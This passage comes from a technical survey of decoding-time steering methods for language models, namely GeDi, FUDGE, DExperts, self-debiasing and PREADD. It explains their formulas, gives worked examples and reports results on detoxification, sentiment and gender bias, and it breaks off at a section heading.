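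Unlike top-k and nucleus sampling, this filter removes tokens that the classifier rates badly, so it helps prevent text of the wrong class but does little to prevent nonsense. To avoid nonsense, Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty like CTRL's. Greedy decoding gives only one text per prompt, so they varied the prompts to get varied texts.

#### The hybrid training loss

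A class-conditional model can be a good writer and a poor classifier. Ordinary training rewards it for predicting the next word, and most words in a film review are about equally likely whether or not the reviewer enjoyed the film. The model can achieve nearly all of the possible improvement without learning the small differences between labels that GeDi depends on. Krause and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

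L = λ × L(generative) + (1 − λ) × L(discriminative).

The generative loss is the average negative log-probability of each token given the correct label. The discriminative loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label given the text, calculated with the length-normalised formula. Training is purely generative when λ = 1. Krause and colleagues used λ = 0.6 for sentiment and toxicity and 0.8 for topics.

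The benefit of hybrid training depends on the task. For news topics, a separate classifier recognised the intended topic in 74 per cent of texts when the guide was trained with the hybrid loss (λ = 0.8), and in 61 per cent when it was trained purely generatively. For sentiment, the purely generative guide steered slightly more strongly. *BetterV* (2024) reused the method, including its discriminative loss, to guide language models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

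### Why the exponent leaves exact conditioning

Bayes' rule requires ω = 1. In the soup example, ω = 3 raises the probability of "hot" from 0.79 to 0.94, although the classifier's estimates haven't changed. The steered model no longer matches the base model's distribution over positive reviews, and favours the tokens with the highest class probabilities. Raising ω also removes the limit on how far a token can rise. With ω = 30, a token with a class probability of 0.9 gains a factor of about 190,000 over one with 0.6, which can outweigh a very low probability under the base model.

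Length normalisation offsets much of this. Suppose the text so far fits both labels equally well and one token is ten times as probable under the wanted label as under the unwanted one. Exact Bayes' rule multiplies that token's odds against a neutral token by 1.8. With ω = 30 and a learned scale of 1, chosen here for illustration, GeDi multiplies them by 26 at the tenth token, 3.1 at the thirtieth and 1.4 at the hundredth. With these settings, GeDi therefore steers more strongly than Bayes' rule early in a text and more weakly later.

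GeDi's steering also depends on how closely the text so far matches the wanted class. When the text strongly resembles the unwanted class, log P(c | x, v) is close to the average log-ratio multiplied by s, and GeDi acts like an expert and anti-expert with steering strength α = ωs/t. When the text is clearly in the wanted class, P(c | x, v) is close to one for almost every token, and the steering fades out. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues later compared with GeDi, adds the log-ratio itself, so its steering does not fade out in this way.

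An exponent above one can be reasonable. If a classifier gives a mildly rude comment a 0.7 chance of being harmless, exact conditioning treats the comment as harmless seven times in ten. A developer who wants no rude comments needs something stricter. Exact conditioning also carries over every classifier error, and a larger exponent can compensate for an underconfident classifier.

Yang and Klein decided against multiplying the classifier's output by a constant in their couplet and translation experiments. They note that doing so would be trivial but "deviates from our Bayesian factorization". They also describe GeDi as strong but reliant on several heuristics.

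FUDGE's topic experiment departs from exact conditioning. A text about space needn't contain every word on the topic's list, so FUDGE models the topic as a requirement that four randomly chosen words from the list appear. For a list of N words, it adds up the log-probabilities of all N and multiplies the sum by 4/N. This gives the average of the sums for all possible choices of four, whereas exact conditioning on an unknown choice would average the probabilities and then take the logarithm. In practice, the number of required words works much like a steering strength. Raising it from two to eight increased the success score from 0.49 to 0.76 and perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5.

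Later users of FUDGE have mostly restored an adjustable weight. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) subtracts a weighted clickbait score from each candidate. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, used FUDGE to make the 72-billion-parameter chatbot Qwen2.5 speak simpler Japanese. They added 0.8 times the classifier's logits to 0.2 times the chatbot's. Six learners, most of them near beginner level, understood 83.3 per cent of the replies, compared with 39.4 per cent when a short prompt asked for simple language and 58.3 per cent with a detailed prompt.

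This weighting also weakens the base model. When the chatbot's weight is 0.2, a 100-to-1 advantage for one token over another shrinks to only 2.5 to 1 before the classifier is counted. The replies still stayed natural, and Jin and colleagues suspect this was because they had already limited the choice to the chatbot's 50 most probable tokens. Fluency fell sharply once the classifier's share exceeded 0.9.

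Like FUDGE, *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) scores unfinished text by how likely it is to turn out as desired, but it extends many partial texts at once, dropping low-scoring ones and copying high-scoring ones. FUDGE extends a single text and can't go back if the classifier misjudged the opening.

### How contrast removes the style of the training data

GeDi's guide is trained on film reviews or online comments, but users seldom want text that sounds like either. Krause and colleagues expected that dividing by the opposite class would cancel the style both classes share. If the probability of a text under each label is the product of one factor for being a film review and another for its sentiment, the first factor drops out of P(c | x).

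The GeDi paper tested this by having GPT-2 XL continue 50 openings of book chapters, guided by a class-conditional model trained on film reviews. For comparison, the class-conditional model also wrote continuations on its own. Human annotators rated how positive and how book-like each text was, on scales from 1 to 5, and whether it resembled a film review.

| Method | Positivity | Book-like | Resembled a film review |
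|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3% |
| GeDi, positive (λ = 1.0) | 3.85 | 4.11 | 2% |
| Class-conditional model alone, positive (λ = 1.0) | 3.13 | 2.86 | 55% |
| PPLM, positive | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3% |
| GeDi, negative (λ = 1.0) | 1.85 | 3.62 | 16% |
| GeDi, negative (λ = 0.6) | 1.98 | 4.02 | 7% |
| Class-conditional model alone, negative (λ = 1.0) | 2.50 | 2.84 | 63% |
| PPLM, negative | 2.62 | 3.96 | 2% |

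In the positive case the cancellation was almost complete. More than half of the stories generated directly from the class-conditional model turned into film reviews, but only 2 per cent of the texts resembled one when the same model guided GPT-2 XL. Texts generated directly under the positive label were also no more positive than those from unsteered GPT-2 XL, whereas GeDi's were clearly more positive. CTRL did worse still. Its texts were rated slightly less positive under its positive code (2.86) than under its negative one (2.90). Its sentiment codes came from Amazon reviews, and about 30 per cent of its texts resembled such reviews.

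The argument holds less well for negative texts. With purely generative training, 16 per cent of them resembled film reviews, five times the rate for unsteered GPT-2 XL. Review style cancels only where it is separate from sentiment, and some complaints, such as those about a weak plot or bad acting, belong to both. GeDi treats these phrases as evidence of negativity and makes them more likely even in a story. Hybrid training reduced the figure to 7 per cent, but with two annotations for each of 50 texts, the difference amounts to about nine judgements.

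#### Topics outside the training data

For topics, Krause and colleagues put a topic name before each news article and trained the guide to tell matching names from wrong ones. This needs only two labels, true and false, for any number of topics. On a scale from 1 to 5, steering raised relevance from 1.95 to 4.41 for business, from 1.31 to 3.81 for sport, from 1.97 to 3.45 for science and from 2.75 to 3.99 for world news. Linguistic quality fell for all four topics, most for business, where it dropped from 3.44 to 3.21 out of 4.

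The guide was trained on only four topic names but could also steer towards others, such as "space", "history" and "education", presumably because the underlying language model had already learned what those words mean. It worked well after short, neutral openings and less well after long ones. Krause and colleagues tried only topics whose names are single tokens.

### Detoxification and speed

For detoxification, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Their prompts were the openings of toxic comments that a separate classifier was less sure about, chosen so that they could lead to toxic text without being clearly toxic themselves. Human judges rated 100 continuations per method for toxicity, from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and for linguistic quality, from 1 to 4.

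| Method | Toxicity | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, hybrid training (λ = 0.6) | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GeDi, purely generative training (λ = 1.0) | 1.13 | 3.25 |

Both guides cut toxicity above the minimum score of 1 by well over half, with no loss of quality. The purely generative guide scored 0.04 lower on toxicity, but that is equivalent to only four texts in a hundred moving by one grade, so the experiment gives no real reason to prefer it. Hybrid training's advantage in quality was larger than this gap. These human ratings can't be compared with the toxicity probabilities from RealToxicityPrompts.

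The two extra passes cost little because the guide is smaller than the base model.

| Method | Seconds per token | Time for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 0.060 | 15 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 0.095 | 24 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | 3.116 | 13 minutes |

GeDi was more than 30 times as fast as PPLM, and the computation it adds stays the same as the base model grows, so its share of the total falls. It needs only next-token log-probabilities from the base model. Krause and colleagues therefore proposed it for models such as GPT-3, and suggested multiplying in several guides to filter out several kinds of harmful text at once. Each new attribute still requires labelled examples and a newly trained guide.

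## Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert: DExperts

GeDi converts the scores of a class-conditional model into a class probability and uses that probability to steer generation. DExperts steers directly with the logits of two separate models, an expert and an anti-expert, without this conversion. Liu and colleagues tested it in 2021, mainly on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and was already small next to GPT-3.

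### The rule and a worked example

With z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, DExperts draws the next token from

softmax(z′ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where z′ is z after truncation. Writing one token takes four steps:

1. Each of the three models computes its logits for the text so far.
2. DExperts removes every token outside the base model's nucleus (p = 0.9).
3. For each remaining token, it subtracts the anti-expert's logit from the expert's, multiplies the difference by α and adds the result to the base logit.
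4. It applies the softmax and samples from the result without truncating again.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The word "her" is harmless on its own, so no blocklist would contain it, but here it often leads to a violent scene. A model trained on abusive comments may well give it a higher probability than a model trained on inoffensive ones. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 2.

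| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Ratio squared | Base × squared ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| his | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.33 | 5.44 | 1.09 | 0.51 |

The base model's most likely word now has very little probability. The most likely word is now "the", because it has the highest ratio, even though the base model and the expert both give "his" a higher probability than "the". With α = 1, "his" would still lead with 0.46, followed by "the" with 0.40 and "her" with 0.14. With α = 5, "the" would have 0.71. A larger α gives the ratio more weight relative to the base model's probabilities.

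Liu and colleagues say that a token needs a high probability under the base model and the expert and a low one under the anti-expert. The formula doesn't require a high probability under the expert, because a token that is unlikely under both the expert and the anti-expert can still have a high ratio, like the stray token in the soup example. Truncation guards against this. In the present example, all three words are in the nucleus because "her" and "his" have a combined probability of only 0.80.

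The drawback is that steering has no effect when the base model gives one word a probability above 0.9, because that word is then the only candidate, whatever the value of α.

### Class odds instead of class probability

DExperts and GeDi start from the same kind of information. Suppose that the expert and anti-expert are GeDi's class-conditional model under its two labels. For a text x and a candidate token v, Bayes' rule then gives

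P(c | x, v) / P(c̄ | x, v) = [P(c | x) / P(c̄ | x)] × [P⁺(v | x) / P⁻(v | x)].

The left side is the odds that the text belongs to the wanted class after v is added. The first factor on the right is the same odds before v is added. It is the same for every candidate, so renormalising removes it. Multiplying by the ratio of expert to anti-expert therefore has the same effect as multiplying by the class odds. DExperts raises the class odds to the power α, whereas GeDi raises the class probability to the power ω.

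The difference matters most when the text already looks safe. Suppose a text has a 0.99 chance of being harmless after one candidate and a 0.999 chance after another. The second probability is only 1.009 times the first, and raising that ratio to the power ω = 30 favors the second candidate by a factor of only 1.3. But the odds rise about tenfold, from 99 to 999, and raising that ratio to the power α = 2 gives a factor of about 100.

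GeDi's length normalisation adds a further difference. As Krause and colleagues note, with two classes the class probability is a sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + exp(−y)), of a difference between logarithms. Write ℓ(v) for the candidate's log-ratio, L for the sum of the log-ratios of all earlier tokens, t for the number of tokens, s for GeDi's learned scale and b for its bias towards the wanted class. Before GeDi's filter and DExperts' truncation, the two methods add these amounts to the base logit of v:

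- GeDi: ω log σ(b + (s/t)(L + ℓ(v)))
- DExperts: α ℓ(v)

The history L appears only in GeDi's term. If ℓ(v) rises slightly, that term rises ω(s/t)(1 − p) times as much, where p is the class probability. At a given position, this multiplier is a tenth of its maximum when p = 0.9 and a hundredth when p = 0.99. For DExperts, the multiplier is always α.

In DExperts, the expert and anti-expert both condition on the earlier text when they predict the next token. But DExperts doesn't average in the log-ratios of earlier tokens, so a harmless opening doesn't offset a later slur. This suits toxicity, where one sentence can make a whole page unacceptable. A slur after fifty harmless words hardly changes GeDi's average log-ratio, while DExperts penalises the slur by its own full log-ratio. But DExperts also keeps altering text that needs no correction, wherever the expert and anti-expert disagree for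 reasons other than toxicity.

In GeDi's detoxification experiments, some texts generated with the hybrid-trained guide stopped in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues suggest that the guide, which relies on the class of the whole text, couldn't confidently classify a text as non-toxic until it had finished, and that this favoured ending early. They fixed the problem by setting a bias of 2 towards the non-toxic class and making the filter stricter. DExperts doesn't estimate the class of the text, so its formula favours an early ending only if the expert gives the end-of-text token a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

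### Detoxifying GPT-2 Large

Liu and colleagues made both the expert and the anti-expert by fine-tuning GPT-2 on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on the roughly 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic, and the expert on the 1.4 million that no rater had marked as toxic. They made small, medium and large versions of each model, with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters.

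The test used 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with α = 2. The comparison systems included GPT-2 Large, further trained on the least toxic 2 per cent of an open replica of its training data, and the large non-toxic expert used alone. In the "anti-expert only" version, the base model also served as the expert. Because PPLM is slow, Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts.

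| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert by itself | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Further training on harmless text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
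| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

With large experts, DExperts cut the toxicity probability by three-quarters, from 0.520 to 0.128. If every prompt carried the same risk, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from about 2.9 per cent to less than 0.6 per cent. Perplexity rose by about a quarter, and variety hardly changed. Further training gave a similar perplexity but lowered the toxicity probability only to 0.360. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) later found in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* that DExperts reduced GPT-2 Small's share of toxic continuations from 4.2 per cent to zero.

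Expert size made little difference to toxicity. The small pair scored slightly better than the large one, but at a higher perplexity (38.20 against 32.41). This doesn't show that small experts steer better, because all three pairs used the same α, and a lower α might have given the small pair the same scores as the large one. The useful finding is that models with a sixth of the base model's parameters can steer it. Researchers later applied the same formula to the difference between a small model before and after instruction tuning.

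The comparison with GeDi is less conclusive than the gap in toxicity suggests. Liu and colleagues take their results to show that combining the models' probabilities directly is more effective than turning them into class probabilities, but the two systems also differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues used GeDi's published guide, which was trained on a different set of comments. They ran GeDi with nucleus sampling at its recommended settings, including the exponent of 30 and the repetition penalty, which Krause and colleagues had chosen for greedy decoding. By contrast, they picked α for DExperts after looking at its trade-off between toxicity and fluency. Some of GeDi's perplexity of 60 may come from using settings chosen for a different decoding method.

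#### Human ratings and running time

Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare continuations from DExperts with those from GPT-2, PPLM, the further-trained model and GeDi. Three workers rated each of the 960 pairs, which came from 120 prompts. In all four comparisons, they judged DExperts less toxic more often than the other system. In the comparison with GPT-2, they chose DExperts as less toxic 10 per cent more often than they chose GPT-2.

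That margin looks small next to the fall in toxicity probability because the workers saw continuations picked at random, not the worst of 25, and most of what GPT-2 writes after a harmless prompt is harmless. The workers also rated DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, although Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce the fluency ratings.

Running three models slows generation. On the same graphics processor, a 20-token continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 Large alone, 0.19 seconds with small experts added and 0.33 seconds with large ones. DExperts with medium experts took 0.24 seconds, slightly less than GeDi with its medium-sized guide (0.28 seconds), and PPLM took 25 seconds.

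### Steering GPT-3 with GPT-2 experts

Like GeDi, DExperts needs only the base model's output scores, so it can steer a model that runs on someone else's servers. Liu and colleagues tried this with Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered through its API. The API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, but these are enough for the arithmetic. The other tokens can't be chosen, as in top-k sampling with k = 100.

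The experts were the large GPT-2 models from the main experiment, which could be combined with Ada because GPT-3 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2. Ada's toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, and its average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293. Both results are slightly lower than those for GPT-2 Large with the same experts. So an expert doesn't have to be a fine-tuned copy of the model it steers. But the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-2 experts would steer the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose predictions might differ more from theirs than Ada's do.

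### How much labelled text the experts need

Someone applying their own definition of harmful language is unlikely to have 160,000 labelled examples. Liu and colleagues therefore trained large experts and anti-experts on five smaller datasets, from 40,960 to about 10 million tokens, and tested each pair on 1,000 prompts.

DExperts brought average maximum toxicity down to about GeDi's level with an anti-expert fine-tuned on only 40,960 tokens, or about 650 toxic comments. That is less than 0.4 per cent of the original toxic training set, and fine-tuning on it took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The expert had a training set of the same size, so repeating this would require about 1,300 labelled comments in all. More data improved the results further.

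Such a small number of examples is probably enough because GPT-2 had already learned to write abuse from the web pages it was trained on. Fine-tuning only has to make abuse more likely in one model and less likely in the other. An attribute that is rare in the base model's training data might need many more examples.

### Sentiment and the hard prompts

In the second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large towards positive or negative text. They trained the experts on just under 5,000 film reviews for each sentiment, and the small experts took about half a minute each to train. The same pair of models works for both sentiments, because a negative α swaps the expert and anti-expert. They set α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text.

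The prompts came from ordinary web pages, so the experts had to steer text on subjects outside their training data. To sort the prompts by difficulty, Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue each of 100,000 prompts 25 times and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. They called a prompt neutral if 12 or 13 continuations were positive, negative if none were, and positive if 24 or 25 were. Steering is hard when the target sentiment is the opposite of the prompt's. The table gives the results for positive steering.

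| Method | Positive continuations, neutral prompts | Positive continuations, negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0% | 29.28 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.11 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.00 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.79 |
| Further training on positive text | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.52 |
| Positive expert by itself | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |
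| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| DExperts, small experts | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.08 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.83 |

On neutral prompts, DExperts almost always produced positive text. On negative prompts it did so a little over a third of the time, more than any other method except the positive expert by itself. GPT-2 scored 0 per cent on the negative prompts because Liu and colleagues chose prompts for which all 25 of its continuations were negative. Fresh continuations would probably score slightly higher, since a prompt that leads to positive text 5 per cent of the time still has a 28 per cent chance of giving 25 negative continuations. This selection effect is far too small to explain an improvement of 36 points.

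Steering towards negative text worked better than steering towards positive text. On positive prompts, the share of positive continuations fell from 99.1 to 36.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse. GPT-2's tendency towards negative text probably contributes, since more of the 100,000 prompts led to mostly negative continuations than to mostly positive ones.

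These scores may favour DExperts, because the classifier was trained on the same film reviews as the experts, which may have picked up phrases it rewards. GeDi's guide was trained on a different collection, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap between the methods. When Liu and colleagues retrained the guide on the experts' reviews, GeDi did one or two percentage points worse. Human raters also preferred DExperts. When the task was to continue positive prompts with negative text, they chose its output over that of GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and the further-trained model in 62 to 78 per cent of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment but was much less fluent and strayed further from the topic.

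Comparing DExperts with the positive expert alone shows what the arithmetic adds to fine-tuning. The positive expert did best on negative prompts, but its perplexity was 64 because it tended to turn every subject into a film. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt is "Trust in automation can only evolve from". The positive expert continued with the heart of the story and a fresh premise, and the negative expert mentioned old Hollywood. DExperts used the same two models but stayed on the subject. It wrote about businesses building stronger relationships when steered toward positive sentiment, and about automation failing because of its incoherent logic when steered toward negative. As with GeDi, the style that the two film-review models share largely cancels in the subtraction.

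### Why avoiding something still takes an expert

Detoxification only requires a model to avoid something, so subtracting a model of toxic text might seem to be enough. The anti-expert-only version tests this. With the base model in the expert's place, the formula becomes

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻).

The version with only an anti-expert needs no examples of harmless text, and it still scored slightly better than GeDi on toxicity (0.191 against 0.217). With the same α, the full method with large experts lowered toxicity further, to 0.128, and had a perplexity of 32 instead of 52.

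Used alone, the non-toxic expert had a toxicity probability of 0.464, not much below GPT-2's 0.520, so the full method's good results don't come from an especially harmless expert. Liu and colleagues think no language model can be entirely free of social bias. The expert is meant to model the same kind of online comment as the anti-expert, so that subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the difference in toxicity.

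Without the expert, the base model takes its place in the subtraction, which then compares online comments with general web text. The anti-expert gives high probabilities to insults, but also to slang, direct address and other habits of people arguing online. All of these lose probability, whether or not they are toxic. The contrast may also be weaker for the words it is meant to suppress. In the example of the rejected advance, the base model gives "her" 0.50 and the anti-expert gives it 0.60, so their ratio is close to one. The anti-expert-only formula with α = 2 leaves "her" at 0.31, "his" at 0.38 and "the" at 0.31. The full formula reduced "her" to 0.03 because the expert gave it only 0.20.

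The formula also multiplies the base model's logits by three when α is 2. Where the anti-expert makes the same predictions as the base model, the subtraction exactly cancels this. Where the anti-expert is less certain, the resulting distribution is sharper than the base model's and puts most of the probability on a few tokens. This may be why distinct triples fell from 0.85 to 0.73, a loss of variety that the other versions of DExperts avoided.

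The expert matters even more for sentiment. Subtracting only a negative model gave 60.7 per cent positive continuations on neutral prompts and 4.4 per cent on negative ones. The second figure may be hardly better than no steering, given how Liu and colleagues selected the prompts. The full method gave eight times as many positive continuations on negative prompts, though the comparison isn't quite fair because it used α = 3.2 rather than 2. Text can be unlike a bad review without being positive, for example if it states a plain fact or changes the subject. The positive expert distinguishes between the many alternatives to which the negative model assigns equally low probability.

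### Choosing the steering strength

α can be adjusted for each text, whereas further training fixes the degree of an attribute in the model. Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts and found that fluency fell smoothly as sentiment grew stronger in either direction. They chose 3.2 because beyond roughly that point, each further loss of fluency brought a smaller gain in sentiment. For toxicity, they tried values from 1.0 to 2.2 and found a similar trade-off.

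One example shows how α can change the output. The prompt describes a woman who kisses a man, takes suggestive photographs with him and then watches him do something. GPT-2 continued with a sex scene. With DExperts at α = 1, the man did his chores "like a good girlfriend should", and at α = 2 he played drums on a rooftop patio with his band.

As with FUDGE's couplets, some of the rise in perplexity is unavoidable, since a hopeful sentence after a gloomy opening is improbable however well written. The trade-off is smooth when averaged over many prompts, but a particular text can change abruptly, because a small change in α can alter an early word and with it everything that follows.

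With a negative α, the detoxification models generate abusive text, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use such methods to write hateful text on purpose.

DExperts also tested rewriting existing sentences, with less success. It replaced GPT-2 with BART, which can reproduce an input sentence, and steered the output with the sentiment experts. At α = −3.5, a sentence calling oat milk tasty and good for the environment became "Oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment." But at α = −4, cats playing with yarn became cats playing with "rotten cereal", and at α = 2, a complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant". BART received the original sentence, but the experts received only the words generated so far. Their scores could therefore favour a cheerful word over a gloomy one but could not account for the original sentence's meaning.

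## Using prompts in place of trained experts

With a suitable prompt, a base model can serve as its own anti-expert. It continues text in the style of what came before, so a sentence that announces abuse makes abusive words more likely. Running the model with and without this sentence gives two sets of scores to contrast. This requires no labelled comments or fine-tuning, and both sets automatically share a vocabulary.

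### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, published this idea in the same year as DExperts. For toxicity, their added sentence is "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". Their method, self-debiasing, takes four steps to write a token:

1. It runs the model on the text so far, which gives each token v a probability P(v).
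2. It runs the model again with the added sentence in front, which gives P⁻(v).
3. It computes the difference Δ(v) = P(v) − P⁻(v), which is negative for tokens that the added sentence makes more likely.
4. It multiplies P(v) by exp(λΔ(v)) if Δ(v) is negative and leaves it alone otherwise, then renormalises.

The constant λ sets how harsh the penalty is. In the experiments, the multiplier never fell below 0.01. The table applies the rule to the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", using the same invented probabilities as the DExperts example, except that a prompt now produces the anti-expert's column.

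| Next token | Base | With the added sentence | Result, λ = 10 | Result, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| his | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

"His" stays one and a half times as likely as "the" because the added sentence doesn't make either word more likely. The multiplier never exceeds one, so a stray token can't jump in probability as it can when logits are subtracted.

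But self-debiasing subtracts probabilities, while DExperts divides them, so self-debiasing penalises rare words less. At λ = 100, a word whose probability the added sentence raises from 0.01 to 0.05 keeps 2 per cent of its weight, but a rare slur raised from 0.0001 to 0.0005, also a fivefold increase, keeps 96 per cent.

To suppress several attributes at once, self-debiasing runs the model once for each description and uses the lowest Δ(v). Schick and colleagues suppressed six attributes, including threats and profanity, so each token took seven runs. They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to make models write highly toxic text. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more, and each steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

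| Method | Toxic | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Blocklist of 403 words | 44.5% | 27.2% | not reported |
| Further training on harmless text | 51.5% | 32.8% | 18.8 |

These figures count single continuations, so they aren't comparable with toxicity probabilities. Human raters who saw continuations of 100 of the prompts labelled fewer texts toxic than Perspective API did, but they found a similar drop, from 39.0 to 19.7 per cent at λ = 100, with no loss of fluency. At the weakest setting, self-debiasing sometimes changed nothing. For example, after a prompt that quoted a threat, GPT-2 XL repeated "I'm going to kill you" three times with or without it.

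Schick and colleagues also tried the method on BERT and RoBERTa, which predict hidden words inside a sentence instead of the next word. The test pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, and the score is how often the model gives the first a higher probability, so 50 per cent is ideal. With λ = 50, the score fell from 60.5 to 56.8 per cent for the smaller BERT, from 59.7 to 56.4 for the larger and from 65.5 to 58.8 for RoBERTa. All three models got worse on stereotypes about sexual orientation. Schick and colleagues point out that both sentences in such a pair can be discriminatory, in which case a prompt that describes discrimination doesn't separate them.

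### PREADD: one formula for both directions

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, returned to the log-ratio. PREADD puts a prefix r in front of the text x and measures how much it changes each token's log-probability:

d(v) = log P(v | r, x) − log P(v | x).

It then adds α times this difference to the original log-probability, so that

new probability of v ∝ P(v | r, x)^α × P(v | x)^(1−α).

With α = 0 the prefix has no effect, and α = 1 is ordinary prompting. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect of the prefix, and negative values steer away from it. At α = −1 the formula is the anti-expert-only version of DExperts at a strength of 1, with a prompted model as the anti-expert. In the example above, this setting lowers "her" only to 0.40.

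Pei and colleagues ran their main experiments on OPT-6.7B, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters. They set α to −1 for toxicity and gender bias, where the prefixes described the text as toxic or stereotyped, and to 2 for sentiment. As the trained controller for comparison, they used Yang and Klein's FUDGE rather than DExperts, with a fine-tuned 125-million-parameter OPT model as its classifier. The "direct prompt" asked for text without toxicity or stereotypes, or for text with the wanted sentiment.

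| Method | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, most toxic prompts | Gender bias | Positive review turned negative | Negative review turned positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.152 | 0.375 | 0.201 | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| Direct prompt | 0.200 | 0.441 | 0.254 | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| FUDGE | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.201 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| PREADD | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 63.1% | 62.4% |

Toxicity here is the average Perspective API score of the continuations. Asking the base model not to write toxic text raised this score. A plausible reason, given earlier by Schick and colleagues, is that people say a text is not racist mainly when a reader might think it is, so saying this makes racism a more likely subject. PREADD avoids the negation by using a prompt that describes toxic text and subtracting that prompt's effect on the model's logits.

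On random prompts, the difference between PREADD and FUDGE was not statistically significant. On the most toxic prompts, PREADD did clearly better, and human judges rated 43.8 per cent of its continuations toxic, against 56.0 per cent for the unsteered model. A variant whose prefix was the most similar sentence from a bank of 1,000 toxic ones had toxicity scores of 0.122 on random prompts and 0.326 on toxic ones.

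#### Gender bias

In the gender bias test, the model was given a sentence about one of 40 occupations and predicted the next pronoun. Bias is the distance between the probability of a female pronoun and 0.5, averaged over the occupations. PREADD raised this probability from 0.276 to 0.514 for "mechanic" and from 0.205 to 0.435 for "farmer". But it also raised the probability for eight of the ten occupations that were already above 0.5 with OPT alone, including "hairdresser" (0.699 to 0.750) and "supervisor" (0.559 to 0.682). Much of the improvement therefore comes from a general shift towards female pronouns, which lowers the average bias because most occupations started below 0.5. FUDGE had no effect, probably because its classifier had only 792 training examples.

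#### Sentiment

PREADD at α = 1 should match the direct prompt exactly, but Pei and colleagues report success rates of 41.2 per cent and 30.7 per cent respectively on the positive-to-negative sentiment task. With 1,000 prompts, chance can't plausibly explain that gap, which is as large as PREADD's lead over FUDGE. An unreported difference in the set-up may account for part of that lead.

Success on this task peaked at α = 2 and fell to 46.6 per cent at α = 3, while perplexity rose from 68 to 88. Pei and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction inflating the scores of nonsensical tokens. They sampled from the whole vocabulary and suggest truncating it first, as DExperts does.

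### Larger models respond better to the description

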